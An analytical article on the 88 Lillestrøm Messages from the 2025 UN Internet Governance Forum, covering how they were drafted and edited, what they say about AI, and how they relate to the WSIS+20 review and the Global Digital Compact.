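# The Lillestrøm Messages of the 2025 UN Internet Governance Forum

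## What the Forum is and how the Messages were written

The Lillestrøm Messages are 88 short policy statements from the 20th annual meeting of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which Norway hosted in the town of Lillestrøm from 23 to 27 June 2025. The IGF is the United Nations' yearly open meeting on internet policy. The UN calls it "multistakeholder", meaning that governments, companies, civil society groups, engineers and academics all take part. Participants discuss policy but do not negotiate treaties or make rules. The Messages cover topics ranging from undersea cables and child safety to artificial intelligence (AI). The IGF's *Lillestrøm IGF Messages* (2025) lists each Message as a bullet point, and its introduction presents them as an overview of "current thinking" for decision-makers.

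### The Forum and its mandate

The IGF grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit that met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. In Geneva, governments agreed on the WSIS action lines, fields of work numbered C1 to C11 for spreading the benefits of information technology. They could not agree on who should run the internet, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG), in which officials sat alongside experts from outside government. Governments adopted the group's working definition at Tunis. It describes internet governance as the shared principles, rules and procedures that governments, companies and civil society, each in their own role, develop and apply to shape how the internet evolves and how people use it.

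That definition is in the Tunis Agenda, which governments adopted on 18 November 2005 and which also created the IGF. In paragraph 72, they asked the Secretary-General to convene a forum for discussing public policy on the internet, and allowed it to point out emerging issues, make recommendations where appropriate, and publish its proceedings. Under paragraph 77, the forum has no oversight role, does not replace existing organisations, and is a non-binding process. Its publications can therefore inform or persuade a government but cannot oblige it to act.

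The Forum's first meeting opened on 30 October 2006. The General Assembly extended the Forum's mandate for ten years on 16 December 2015, in resolution 70/125, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Summary* (2025). The Lillestrøm meeting fell in the last year of that mandate, while the General Assembly was preparing WSIS+20, the 20-year review of WSIS that would determine whether the Forum continued.

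In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact (GDC), a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and AI with five objectives. It addresses many of the same issues as WSIS, so participants in Lillestrøm also had to consider how the two processes should fit together.

Several bodies support the Forum between meetings. The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs administers its secretariat. A Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), whose members the Secretary-General appoints, plans the programme, and a separate Leadership Panel advises on strategy and visibility. For 2025 the Secretary-General departed from the usual selection process and appointed 40 former members of the MAG and the original WGIG, so that people with long experience of the process would guide the Forum through the review year. Working groups on particular subjects meet all year, and by mid-2025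 there were also 177 national, regional and youth forums modelled on the IGF.

More than 9,435 people registered for the Lillestrøm meeting, according to the Internet Governance Forum's summary. Of these, 3,435 came in person, from 165 countries, and over 6,000 took part online. The total is approximate because the online figure is rounded. Civil society was the largest group, at 32% of participants. The programme had 262 sessions, including 54 open forums run by governments and international organisations, 52 workshops, 35 lightning talks and 34 events on the day before the official opening.

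### From session to Message

To draft the Messages, the secretariat first asked the people who ran the sessions to write down key takeaways and "call-to-action points" by the end of the day of their session, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026). It then selected and edited this material, along with reports from the national and regional forums, and arranged the results under the meeting's four themes: digital cooperation, digital trust and resilience, universal access and digital rights, and sustainable and responsible innovation. Each theme opens with a row of codes linking it to GDC objectives, WSIS action lines and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

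The secretariat published a draft of the Messages on the afternoon of 27 June, the last day of the meeting. Anyone could then comment by email until 14 July, according to a notice from the Internet Governance Forum (2025). The secretariat then produced the final version, which it attached to the summary report and issued in the six official UN languages. The intended readers included the diplomats working on the WSIS+20 review. IISD's *IGF 2025 Contributes to Global Digital Compact Implementation, WSIS+20* (2025) lists the GDC, WSIS+20 and the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development among the processes that the takeaways were meant to inform.

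No one voted on the text or signed it at any stage. The Internet Governance Forum's call for comments described the Messages as the "outcome document" of the meeting. In UN practice, that phrase often means a text that governments have negotiated and adopted, such as Resolution 70/125, the outcome document of the 2015 review. The Messages do not have that standing, and a government does not break any commitment by ignoring one of them.

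The disclaimer on the first page states that the views in the document "do not necessarily reflect those of the United Nations Secretariat". A department of the UN Secretariat administers the IGF's own secretariat, so the organisation whose staff chose and edited the statements does not adopt them as its position. No other named body adopts them either. Close to 120 members of parliament and parliamentary staff also met in Lillestrøm that week, and the statement from their sessions begins "We, parliamentarians taking part". The Messages also use "we" freely, as in "We need to empower internet users in rural areas", but never identify who it refers to.

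The Forum's practice of naming its messages after the host city dates from its 2017 meeting in Geneva. Europe's regional forum, EuroDIG, does much the same, and its 2025 brochure is titled *Messages from Strasbourg* (EuroDIG, 2025).

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The secretariat published both the draft and the final version of the Internet Governance Forum's *Lillestrøm IGF Messages* (2025), so readers can see what changed between them. The draft has 85 bullet points and the final version has 88.

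| Theme | Draft, 27 June | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Digital trust and resilience | 17 | 19 |
| Sustainable and responsible innovation | 25 | 25 |
| Universal access and digital rights | 21 | 19 |
| Digital cooperation | 22 | 25 |
| Total | 85 | 88 |

The secretariat added five Messages. One, on trust, recommends "security-by-design mandates", requirements that makers build security into a product from the start. Another proposes that the IGF host focused discussions on keeping encryption strong while allowing "lawful access" by the authorities. A third warns of dependence on large technology companies and suggests that a move away from deregulation "may be necessary". The fourth points out that technical standards can affect human rights and recommends helping non-engineers take part in setting those standards. The last concerns fragmentation, the risk that the single global internet breaks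 up into separate national or commercial parts.

The final version omits two of the draft's Messages. The first urged more openness and cooperation among official aid donors, companies and philanthropists who pay for internet access. The second, a single sentence, recommended judging connectivity by how people use and benefit from the internet instead of by traditional measures. The final version also drops the draft's "Funding" heading. The other item under that heading now appears in shorter form under digital public infrastructure.

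Many of the remaining statements were reworded, and some of the changes alter the meaning. For example, the draft proposed exploring "the possibility" of a multistakeholder mechanism to secure funding and political commitment for responding to wars and other emergencies that cut communications. The final version, three weeks later, begins the sentence with "The establishment of a multi-stakeholder mechanism" and treats the mechanism as the way a timely response will be achieved.

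Other edits made the text more cautious. The draft described the GDC as a practical framework that "guides our daily work", while the final version says it "should guide" that work. The draft also claimed that digital inequality is no longer mainly a matter of network coverage, because 98% of unconnected people live where there is a mobile signal. The final version drops the percentage and limits the point to "the large group" of unconnected people who live within coverage. Women and girls, "the most affected group" by online threats in the draft, became "amongst the most affected". The edits made after the comment period therefore strengthened some claims and softened others. Neither version links any change to a comment, a session or a reason, so readers can see what the secretariat changed but not who asked for it.

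The two versions also give different counts of the sessions they draw on, "over 150" in the draft and 262 in the final. The Internet Governance Forum's *Draft IGF 2025 Summary* (2025), published on the same day as the draft Messages, contains both numbers, 262 for the sessions at the meeting and "over 150" for those behind the Messages. None of these documents explains the difference. Taken literally, the later figure means that every item in the programme was a source, including the opening and closing ceremonies and an orientation for newcomers. The number of organisers who sent in takeaways would be more useful, but neither version of the Messages gives it.

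### What the procedure can show

A Message is good evidence that somebody at the meeting made a point, that an organiser thought it worth reporting, and that the secretariat kept it. It is poor evidence of how many people agreed, because organisers did not have to test opinion in the room before writing their takeaways, and the Messages do not indicate support or dissent.

At one session, an open forum explaining the WSIS+20 review, the organisers polled the audience on which WSIS initiatives needed more support. According to their entry in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Reports* (2025), 41% chose digital capacity building and 8% chose the IGF as a platform. This was one self-selected audience answering one question, and a person can value the Forum without thinking it most needs support. A subsection of 13 statements in the Messages covers the IGF, the GDC and WSIS, but its length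 is not reliable evidence of how participants ranked the subject.

The session reports also show how much detail the editing removes. Participants in a session on protecting internet access during conflicts named Gaza, Sudan and Syria. The session's report describes deliberate blackouts, attacks on cell towers and repair crews, and over two million people in Gaza cut off from digital communication. The corresponding Message refers to "contexts of conflict and crisis" and names no country or warring party. Its main points are that the internet community has "strong potential for action" and "significant limitations". This summarizes the panel's conclusion fairly but leaves out almost everything that led to it.

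The new Message on fragmentation also closely resembles an earlier discussion, this one in the Forum's policy network on that subject. There Michel Lambert, general manager of the organisation eQualitie, warned that censorship and internet shutdowns were becoming normal. The Message refers instead to "the normalisation of network control", without the words "censorship" or "shutdowns". The discussion is probably the source of this late addition. The change in wording also suggests that the final text is milder than some of the talk behind it, although two examples cannot establish that for all 88 statements.

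The Messages convey disagreement least well. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international civil society network, observed after the meeting that AI had dominated discussion and that "there is no consensus on the risks it poses". This is hard to tell from the Messages, which list statements on AI one after another as though everyone agreed with them. The Message on encryption is a partial exception, since it describes the debate as "entrenched and adversarial". But it then recommends looking for compromise, which is itself a position in the debate that people who see no safe compromise would reject.

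APC's remark comes from the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026 Suggestions (2025 Stocktaking)*, a compilation of 56 written contributions about the 2025 meeting. The complaints relevant to the Messages are more about their usefulness than about whether they were drafted fairly. APC wanted open sessions on a few key themes "to generate some more consolidated messages", which would move some of the synthesis from the secretariat to the participants. The Bangladesh Women Internet Governance Forum said that outputs did not always reach grassroots groups, and asked for a simplified summary of the key messages in more languages, including Bangla. It also noted that several sessions had ended without structured outcomes or next steps, which matters because the Messages are built from session takeaways.

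In its January 2026 progress report, the secretariat describes the drafting steps but does not assess them. It also notes that the planning meetings of February and April 2025 discussed combining the Forum's various results in "a single, consolidated outcome document". The Messages, the parliamentarians' statement and a separate set of messages from young participants nevertheless remained three texts by different writers, which the secretariat reprinted together in the summary report.

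## What the Messages say about artificial intelligence

Just over a quarter of the Messages, 25 of the 88, concern AI. This count includes every Message that names AI, deals with a technology built on it, or appears under an Internet Governance Forum heading that contains the term. Twenty-two name AI. The other three are one each on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people), and the future of work. The last mentions only "technology" but appears under the heading "AI, Work and Skills". A stricter rule would exclude some passing mentions, such as the one in the Message on autonomous weapons, which contains the words "artificial intelligence" only in the name of a commission.

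Fourteen of the 25 fall under the theme of sustainable and responsible innovation, six under digital cooperation, three under universal access and digital rights, and two under digital trust and resilience. The table regroups them by subject.

| Subject | Messages | Actors named |
|---|---|---|
| Work and skills | 4 | Education systems, authors of national strategies |
| Content moderation and journalism | 4 | Media and digital rights organisations |
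| Energy and environment | 2 | Governments, industry, AI developers and deployers |
| Inequality and smaller players | 4 | Small states, start-ups, large technology companies |
| Ethics, regulation and mental health | 4 | Policymakers, developers |
| Deepfakes | 1 | None |
| Autonomous weapons | 1 | Governments, civil society, academia, engineers, industry |
| Global cooperation | 4 | None |
| Reusing the WGIG model | 1 | None |

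Where the table has "none", the Messages describe what should happen but not who should do it. The last row is a suggestion that a mixed group like the WGIG could take on AI governance if governments are deadlocked.

### Work, content moderation and journalism

The Messages on work say that AI changes not only the number of jobs but also "how value is created and who reaps the benefits". According to them, people who can work with AI will be in demand, while those without training or tools may fall behind. One Message adds that policy, not technology, determines the direction of these changes. The Messages call for investment in digital literacy, especially for women, young people and workers in the informal economy. They also call for transparency and fairness in the workplace, and for education that helps people know when to question an AI system. None of the requests specifies an amount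 or a date. The easiest request to check is that national strategies add environmental literacy and "green AI principles" to AI courses, since anyone can read a curriculum, but the Message does not define the principles.

The Message on language models makes the most technical argument in the AI material. Platforms have begun to use LLMs to help decide which posts break their rules. Most take one of a small number of base models and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. The base model's developer has already made choices about data and what counts as harmful, and some of those choices survive the extra training. If a base model wrongly treats a minority dialect as abusive, for instance, many platforms may start with the same fault. The Message calls the result a "concentration of power in content moderation" and warns of discrimination, censorship and surveillance.

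The Message clearly describes how a problem spreads but does not request any action. It does not recommend that platforms disclose which base model they use, or that developers test their models in more languages. The next Message calls for investment in tools that make AI content more transparent, and for product design that includes civil society and underrepresented groups from an early stage. The design request is vague enough that a platform could claim to have met it after a single workshop.

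On journalism, the Messages recommend that media and digital rights organisations form coalitions to study AI's effects, with independent outlets from the Global South taking an active part. Another Message says that declarations on ethical AI are not enough and that someone must "monitor their translation into practice", but it does not specify who.

### Energy, emissions and water

One of the two environmental Messages claims that two approaches already work: energy-efficient models that run at low cost in poor or climate-vulnerable places, and open-source AI, which others can reuse instead of rebuilding the same thing. The other Message makes the document's most specific request about AI. It recommends that governments and industry require AI developers and deployers to "measure and report energy, emissions, and water impacts". The means it lists are sustainability standards, audit frameworks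 and disclosure requirements covering a system's whole life.

Because the Message names actors, quantities and instruments, a reader can check whether a given country follows it by seeing whether that country obliges companies that build or use AI to report these three things. A country that obliges them to report energy but not water has done part of what the Message recommends. Very few of the other AI Messages could be checked this way.

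A legislator would have to settle several details that the Message leaves open. It sets no date or size threshold, so it could apply equally to the developer of a leading model and to a dental practice that uses a chatbot. It does not specify whether the reports go to the public or to a regulator. It also does not define the "lifecycle", so one company might count only the electricity used to train a model while another adds daily use and chip manufacture, and their figures would not be comparable. Deployers that use a model over the internet would depend on the supplier for the numbers. Industry also cannot "require" reporting in the way a government can. It can write reporting into contracts and voluntary standards, but a company may be free to avoid these.

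### The gap between countries

Four Messages deal with unequal access to AI. They describe a widening "AI equity gap" that puts the Global South at risk of exclusion, and attribute it to high deployment costs and limited digital skills. They give no measure of the gap, so the text provides no baseline for judging whether it later narrows. They propose training, infrastructure and support for more languages as remedies.

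The Messages advise smaller states and start-ups to use open-source tools, partnerships and specialist knowledge, and to compete where local trust and expertise "matter more than scale". These states and firms should also present themselves as "co-creators" rather than wait for an invitation. This is sensible as far as it goes, but it is in some tension with the Message on content moderation, and neither Message mentions the other. A small country that adapts an open model for its clinics or courts is doing what the platforms do, and may inherit decisions that a distant developer made during training.

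The Messages also ask large technology companies specifically for "genuine collaboration" with smaller players, which would mean investing in open ecosystems, helping to develop AI that needs little computing power, and building tools jointly. It is clear who should act, but the obligation is so vague that almost any large company could cite a grant programme or a free model as evidence that it already complies.

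### Ethical guidelines and mental health

The call for ethical guidelines shows how little a general Message can settle. It says that implementing such guidelines "is paramount", then lists seven matters to consider when drafting them: privacy and confidentiality, informed consent, bias and fairness, human oversight, continuous improvement, "coding with ethical guardrails", and support for local solutions.

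The Message does not identify which guidelines it means, who should write them or who should follow them. It also refers first to implementing guidelines and then to formulating them, which leaves unclear whether they already exist. A company with a page of principles on its website could claim to have acted on this Message, as could a government that had only published a strategy, and no observer could show that either was wrong. The journalism Message's point about monitoring declarations is a fair criticism of this Message.

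A companion Message lists what may happen without guidelines, including misinformation, harmful stereotypes, privacy violations and systems with "a limited understanding of complex human emotions". Guidelines could plausibly reduce some of these problems. They would not improve a model's understanding of emotions, though they might keep it out of settings where such understanding matters. A third Message under the same heading recommends including mental health and suicide awareness in standards for the internet and AI, with users in control of their own mental health data. Confidentiality and informed consent are familiar terms in medicine, so all three Messages may have come from a discussion of AI in mental health care. If so, the editing removed context that would have made the general statements more useful.

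The remaining Message in this group recommends regulation that "both protects public values and enables innovation". Few people would object to that aim, but it is difficult to apply when a rule would do one at the expense of the other.

### Deepfakes and global cooperation

The Message on deepfakes links the spread of sexual deepfakes to gender-based violence and describes current efforts as fragmented. It recommends investment in "localized detection datasets", which are collections of local examples for training and testing detection software, and in "immutable image technologies". It does not explain the second term, which probably refers to records that show whether someone has altered a picture. It also does not say who should provide the datasets or the technologies.

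The four Messages on global cooperation are the least specific. One states that "AI must be governed with human rights at the core" and that AI should support sustainable development, gender equality and cultural diversity. Others recommend partnerships for digital skills, as well as AI and datasets in local languages. Another, with the most pointed wording, recommends that civil society, independent experts and underrepresented communities take part in AI governance so that "authoritarian or purely commercial interests" do not dominate it. Governments negotiating a joint text would probably have struck out "authoritarian", but the secretariat could leave it in because no government had to sign.

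### The Forum's own AI network

The Forum has a year-round working group on this subject, the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI), which is open to anyone. It grew out of the Messages from the 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa, which suggested that such a network "could be considered", according to the network's *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025). It began work in 2023, and the MAG has approved it one year at a time since.

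This Message was clearly followed by action, probably because the Forum could carry out the suggestion itself. The MAG endorses the work done between annual meetings, so the suggestion did not need a treaty, a law or much money. The result was only part of what the Addis Ababa text proposed. The network was meant to review how various AI principles were working in practice, "with appropriate tools and metrics". Its reports for 2023 and 2024 contain useful analysis and recommendations on subjects such as legal liability, labour, race and gender, the environment, and how different countries' rules fit together, but they do not measure who keeps to which principles.

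At Lillestrøm, the PNAI held a session on 25 June about the Forum's role in AI governance. The discussion was sharper than the Messages. *IGF 2025 Global AI Governance* (Nisar, Zunair and colleagues, 2025) reports that several speakers wanted mandatory assessments of how AI systems affect people's rights. Paloma Lara-Castro of the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales presented research on governments that use AI in public services, often without such assessments, and hand sensitive decisions to unregulated contractors. One of the session's conclusions was that trust requires enforcement and redress, "not voluntary compliance". Participants also suggested a "digital development tax" and African-led data infrastructure.

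Data was a particular grievance. Digital Watch's *Global AI Governance* (2025), a record of the session, includes a question from Kossi Amessin of Benin, who asked how Africans could train AI in their own laboratories when their data is stored in centres abroad. The Messages recommend local datasets and "data agency" for users in the Global South, but they propose no tax and no mandatory rights assessment for AI, and they do not mention data leaving a country for someone else's profit.

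The PNAI's policy brief, which followed in November 2025, is mostly about the PNAI itself. It draws on two public sessions, the group's regular meetings and a survey with 24 responses, 20 of them from people already active in the Forum. Its main recommendation is to make the network a permanent AI track with steady resources. None of the 88 Lillestrøm Messages mentions the network, so the brief could not cite them in support of this recommendation.

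However, the brief is easier to check than the Messages. It proposes appointing two regional leads for each region in 2026, publishing figures on active contributors every year, and holding networking meetings every quarter. The PNAI could be precise because its own members could do these things, whereas a Message addressed to governments and companies has to persuade people who may not have attended.

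### The parliamentarians' statement

The members of parliament who met in Lillestrøm could do more than most participants because their institutions pass laws. Their statement, in the Internet Governance Forum's summary report, includes a call to "establish transparency standards for digital platforms and algorithmic accountability". Algorithmic accountability usually means that those who run automated systems must explain them and answer for their effects. The parliamentarians do not define the term or specify which systems it should cover.

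A more concrete Message on this subject recommends giving researchers access to algorithms and content flows on large platforms, though it falls outside the count of 25 because it does not mention AI. The parliamentarians also favour a mix of public policy, shared regulation and "voluntary mechanisms" for platforms. That position is softer than the one the PNAI session reached on AI that same week, so the Forum produced no single view on whether companies can be trusted to regulate themselves.

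The AI request in the Messages that is easiest to check is for the Forum, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (the world organisation of parliaments) and UN bodies to publish regular progress reports on how parliaments carry out the Union's 2024 resolution on AI, democracy and human rights.

### What the text leaves out

The Messages do not mention people losing control of advanced AI systems. They do not recommend testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities before release, limiting the computing power used to train them, or reporting serious AI incidents. They include "human oversight" in a list for ethical guidelines, but they mention testing only in connection with involving underrepresented groups in product design, and audits only for environmental effects.

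The Messages also do not name the UN's scientific panel on AI or its global dialogue on AI governance. This is partly because the General Assembly established the two bodies only in August 2025, after the comment period had closed. But the plans were already public, and the PNAI had sent the UN detailed advice on both early in the year, including a suggestion that the dialogue draw attention to "emerging critical risk scenarios".

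The Forum's summary report does not explain the omissions, but the way sessions were chosen and summarised may be one reason. The organisers chose from over 730 session proposals, under themes drawn from a public call. A subject that nobody proposed, or that an organiser left out of a session's takeaways, had little chance of becoming a Message. Attendance may also have mattered. Civil society was the largest group, and many of its organisations work on rights, access and discrimination. Specialists in the most advanced models may prefer to take their concerns to AI summits or safety institutes.

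The secretariat is less likely to have cut these subjects out. In the 2025 brief, PNAI members listed 11 topics for future work in their own words, including education, health, quantum computing, climate and youth leadership. None is about losing control of AI or testing frontier models. The entry on quantum computing briefly mentions "AI safety", and the entry on cybersecurity mentions attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with training data. The parliamentarians, who wrote their own statement, refer to the risks of "unregulated emerging technologies" but do not raise these subjects either. Three groups of writers omitted these subjects, which suggests that the omission reflects the interests of the people who attend the Forum.

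### Autonomous weapons

The Message on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, is the only one about AI with a deadline. It cites a call by the UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross for the negotiation of a legally binding instrument "by 2026". The wording does not make clear whether negotiations should start or finish by then. The Message also recommends that discussions be inclusive and transparent, and not confined to "closed, specialised forums".

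The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru then suggested a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Support for some form of control was wide, and 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots put the number of countries in favour of binding rules at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

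That was not enough, because the Convention's members decide by consensus. They agreed to start drafting rules but left open whether the rules will be binding. The United States and Russia have both opposed a binding instrument. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument.

Governments have therefore missed the 2026 date on either reading of the Message, although they have moved from discussing rules to drafting them. None of these accounts links that step to Lillestrøm, and the campaign for a treaty is much older than the Message. The request for openness has also not been met so far. Løvold says that Schialer and the conference's incoming president prepared the decision in closed-door consultations with diplomatic missions in Geneva.

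## What the Messages asked of the WSIS+20 review and how they relate to the Global Digital Compact

When the Lillestrøm meeting opened, the IGF had about six months left on its ten-year mandate. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20 Will Decide the IGF's Fate* (2025), which the human rights organisation published a week earlier, noted that this would be the last meeting before governments decided on the mandate's renewal. It said participants might meet again under a renewed mandate, in a "rebranded format", or "not at all".

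The UN General Assembly's *Modalities for the overall review by the General Assembly* (2025), or resolution 79/277, set the rules for that decision. Member states adopted it without a vote on 25 March 2025. It provided for a high-level meeting on 16 and 17 December, negotiations led by two co-facilitators, and consultations with people outside government, according to CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on WSIS+20 review modalities* (2025). Companies, engineers and civil society groups could therefore comment on the text, but only governments would negotiate it.

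The co-facilitators were Suela Janina and Ekitela Lokaale, the UN ambassadors of Albania and Kenya. On 20 June they published an "elements paper", which set out topics and questions ahead of a first draft, and invited written comments until 15 July. The comment period on the draft Messages ended on 14 July, so the diplomats had no final version to read for nearly all of the time allowed for written comments on the paper.

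### The consultation in Lillestrøm

Janina and Lokaale held an open session at the Forum on 25 June. UN DESA's *Summary of the WSIS+20 Open Consultation session with Co-Facilitators* (2025) reports "high-level consensus" on a permanent mandate for the IGF with sustainable funding. Lokaale raised the mandate as a topic for comment but wondered whether it was still a question, because "there seems to be unanimity", according to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *WSIS+ 20 Open Consultation Session with Co facilitators* (2025). Jordan Carter, who spoke for a coalition of technical organisations, argued that permanence would let organisations plan and invest for the long term.

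There was less agreement on AI. Lokaale said the co-facilitators were wondering "how, if at all," the review should deal with AI and data governance, as Digital Watch's *WSIS+20 Open Consultation session with Co-Facilitators* (2025) records. Neil Wilson of the British foreign ministry opposed a separate section on data governance because the GDC had already dealt with it and a UN working group was studying it. Lucia Camacho, from a Latin American NGO, thought the elements paper was moving towards punishment and away from the protection of human rights.

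UN DESA also reports strong agreement at one session that governments should implement the GDC through the existing WSIS bodies. Jorge Cancio of the Swiss government proposed a joint roadmap for doing so. Two days later, Lokaale described "a diversity of views" on the subject, according to Digital Watch's *High Level Session 5 Charting the Path Forward for the WSis+20 Review* (2025). Some wanted WSIS to be the overarching framework, while others wanted the GDC's own processes to run their course.

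Karianne Tung, the digital minister of Norway, the host country, told the same session that WSIS should lead and that governments should implement the GDC together with it. She called a permanent mandate for the IGF "a key priority".

### The 13 Messages on the IGF, the GDC and WSIS

The subsection on these questions is the longest in the document, with 13 Messages. Three of them praise the IGF or recommend preserving it. One calls it a "global public good", and another credits it with helping small and large nations influence the digital future. Neither gives an example of a law or policy that changed because of the IGF. The third recommends keeping the IGF as a place to discuss the internet's technical layer while making room for newer digital issues.

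Two more Messages concern participation by underserved communities and the Global South. Another three, on WSIS and its review, recommend reforming WSIS to deal with digital sovereignty and the power of large platforms, aligning its work more closely with international law, and giving people outside government a real part in both the review and its follow-up.

The most useful Message for a negotiator is a six-part list of ways to strengthen the IGF. The list does not assign them to anyone, so the table adds the bodies best placed to carry them out.

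| Request | Who could act |
|---|---|
| Coordinate with other digital governance bodies | UN agencies and the IGF secretariat |
| Rethink procedures, including how the MAG works | The Secretary-General and the MAG |
| Obtain "more robust funding" | The General Assembly and donors |
| Establish a "longer or permanent mandate" | The General Assembly |
| Share outcomes with more people, including decision-makers | The IGF secretariat |
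| Link global discussions with national and regional forums | The secretariat, the MAG and those forums |

Only the mandate clearly needed a decision by the General Assembly. The mandate request is weaker than what most speakers had asked for on 25 June, because another fixed term of more than ten years would satisfy it. The funding request does not give an amount or a source. A proposal from the European Union was much more specific, with draft wording for the review that would make the IGF a permanent UN body within UN DESA. The IGF's secretariat would have a director, and its funding would come from voluntary donations and the regular UN budget, to which all member states contribute.

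The Messages give one reason for the request about procedures, the need for "solid and permanent institutional knowledge" in the MAG, but do not propose longer terms, a larger staff or any other way to achieve this. CircleID's *A Constitutional Moment for the IGF* argued that questions about the IGF's structure needed a dedicated review in 2026, which would have separated them from the decision on the mandate.

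Tung supported the request to share outcomes more widely. She said better communication of the IGF's results and messages would make them more useful for policymaking. The British minister Maggie Jones went further and suggested the IGF could report to the General Assembly.

The remaining requests for coordination mostly concern the WSIS Forum, a separate annual meeting in Geneva hosted by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. One Message describes poor coordination between the parts of WSIS, including the IGF and the WSIS Forum, as the main gap in the system. Another recommends "integration and coordination mechanisms" between the two meetings, which could mean anything from a shared calendar to a merger.

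The Message about the gap also reports a "shared understanding" that the WSIS action lines are broad enough to apply to new technologies. Many speakers did hold that view, but the Message does not show that the question was still open. On 27 June, Lokaale described three camps, which wanted to leave the action lines alone, update them, or expand them. One proposal at the consultation was to add an action line on gender.

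### The WGIG as a model for AI and data

The proposal to reuse the WGIG model is the most ambitious of the 13. According to the Message, the group showed the "value and viability of real multistakeholder decision-making" in the UN, and its model could help with subjects on which governments are "uncertain or deadlocked", such as data and AI.

The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) had 40 members, who took part as equals and in a personal capacity, so officials could discuss an idea without committing their governments to it. The group met four times in Geneva between November 2004 and June 2005 and consulted the public throughout. Before the negotiations at Tunis, it had to define internet governance, identify the policy issues involved and clarify who was responsible for what.

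To write the definition, members first agreed that a good one should be adequate, generalizable, descriptive, concise and focused on process. They then examined how existing institutions worked and compared definitions that others had proposed. A separate background report recorded the range of opinion and indicated whether the whole group or only some members held each view, so the main report could be short without hiding the disagreements.

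The method produced two lasting results, the Tunis definition and the proposal that became the IGF. But the group was "unable to agree on a single model" for overseeing the internet's core systems, according to the United Nations' *Independent Group Submits Report on Internet Governance in Lead-Up to Tunis Summit* (2005). At the time, the United States alone authorised changes to the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .no.

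It offered four models instead. The first needed no new oversight body but might give governments a stronger advisory role in ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names. The second would create a new body for public policy questions related to ICANN's work. The third would make ICANN answer to a new body linked to the UN, and the fourth would divide policy, oversight and coordination among three new bodies.

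This record supports half of the Message's claim. The WGIG helped governments when they were unsure what a subject included and which institutions it needed. When they were deadlocked, it clarified the options but could not choose between them. "Decision-making" is also the wrong term, because the group only advised the governments that made the decisions. A similar group on AI might usefully produce a common vocabulary and a fair account of the options, but it would be unlikely to settle a dispute between major powers over binding limits.

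The Message probably came from a reunion of former WGIG members on the day before the official opening. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Day 0 Event #79 WGIG+20* (2025) contains the same points about the definition and about new issues such as data and AI. It also includes doubts that the Message omits. Participants discussed how hard it is to reach consensus when everyone has equal standing, and one challenge raised was why governments should care about a forum that only hosts discussions.

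Some participants, including Bertrand de la Chapelle and Jovan Kurbalija, still suggested a new group on AI, data governance and digital justice, according to Digital Watch's *WGIG reunion sparks calls for reform at IGF 2025 in Norway* (2025). The organiser, William Drake, was more cautious. He opened by saying that the speakers did not think the WGIG had been set up "to solve all the problems", according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Event #79 WGIG+20 Glancing Backward and Looking Forward* (2025). The most favourable judgements of the WGIG come largely from people who served on it. Its chair, Nitin Desai, called it "an experiment that worked" in *Reforming Internet Governance* (Drake, 2005) and cited delegates' compliments on its report.

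### How the Messages use the GDC

The table lists the five objectives of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* alongside the codes at the start of each theme in the Messages.

| GDC objective | Trust | Innovation | Rights | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Close digital divides and speed up sustainable development | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. Widen the benefits of the digital economy | No | Yes | Yes | No |
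| 3. Foster a safe, open digital space that protects human rights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Advance responsible and fair data governance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Enhance international governance of AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The codes don't reliably show which objectives the Messages address. Those for the rights theme omit objective 5, although the theme has three Messages under the heading "Ethical AI". Those for the cooperation theme omit objective 1, although its first Message is about digital inequality in developing countries. The codes also apply to whole themes, so a government reporting progress on one objective would have to decide for itself which Messages were relevant.

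Only one of the 88 Messages, under online safety, names the GDC in its text. It uses the wording of the GDC's objective 3, "inclusive, open, safe and secure", and calls this vision "a practical framework" for work such as protecting elections and children. It does not mention any specific GDC commitment or explain what people should do differently because of the GDC.

None of the 13 Messages under the heading "IGF, Global Digital Compact and WSIS" mentions the GDC. The closest is a recommendation to avoid "overlap or fragmentation of mandates within the UN system" by using existing platforms such as the IGF. Overlap was a current issue when the Forum met in June 2025. According to IISD, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Forum that the GDC recognised the IGF as "the primary multi-stakeholder platform for Internet governance issues". But he also described work elsewhere, with governments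 still negotiating the AI panel and dialogue they had agreed to in the GDC, and a new multistakeholder working group dealing with data governance.

The GDC therefore supported the IGF on internet governance but assigned AI and data to other bodies. Both people who wanted the IGF to do more on AI and governments that wanted the new bodies to lead had reason to worry about duplication. The Message does not say which body should defer to the others. It also leaves out Cancio's joint roadmap, the most practical answer offered at the consultation. The proposal for a WGIG on data similarly fails to explain how such a group would differ from the working group that already existed.

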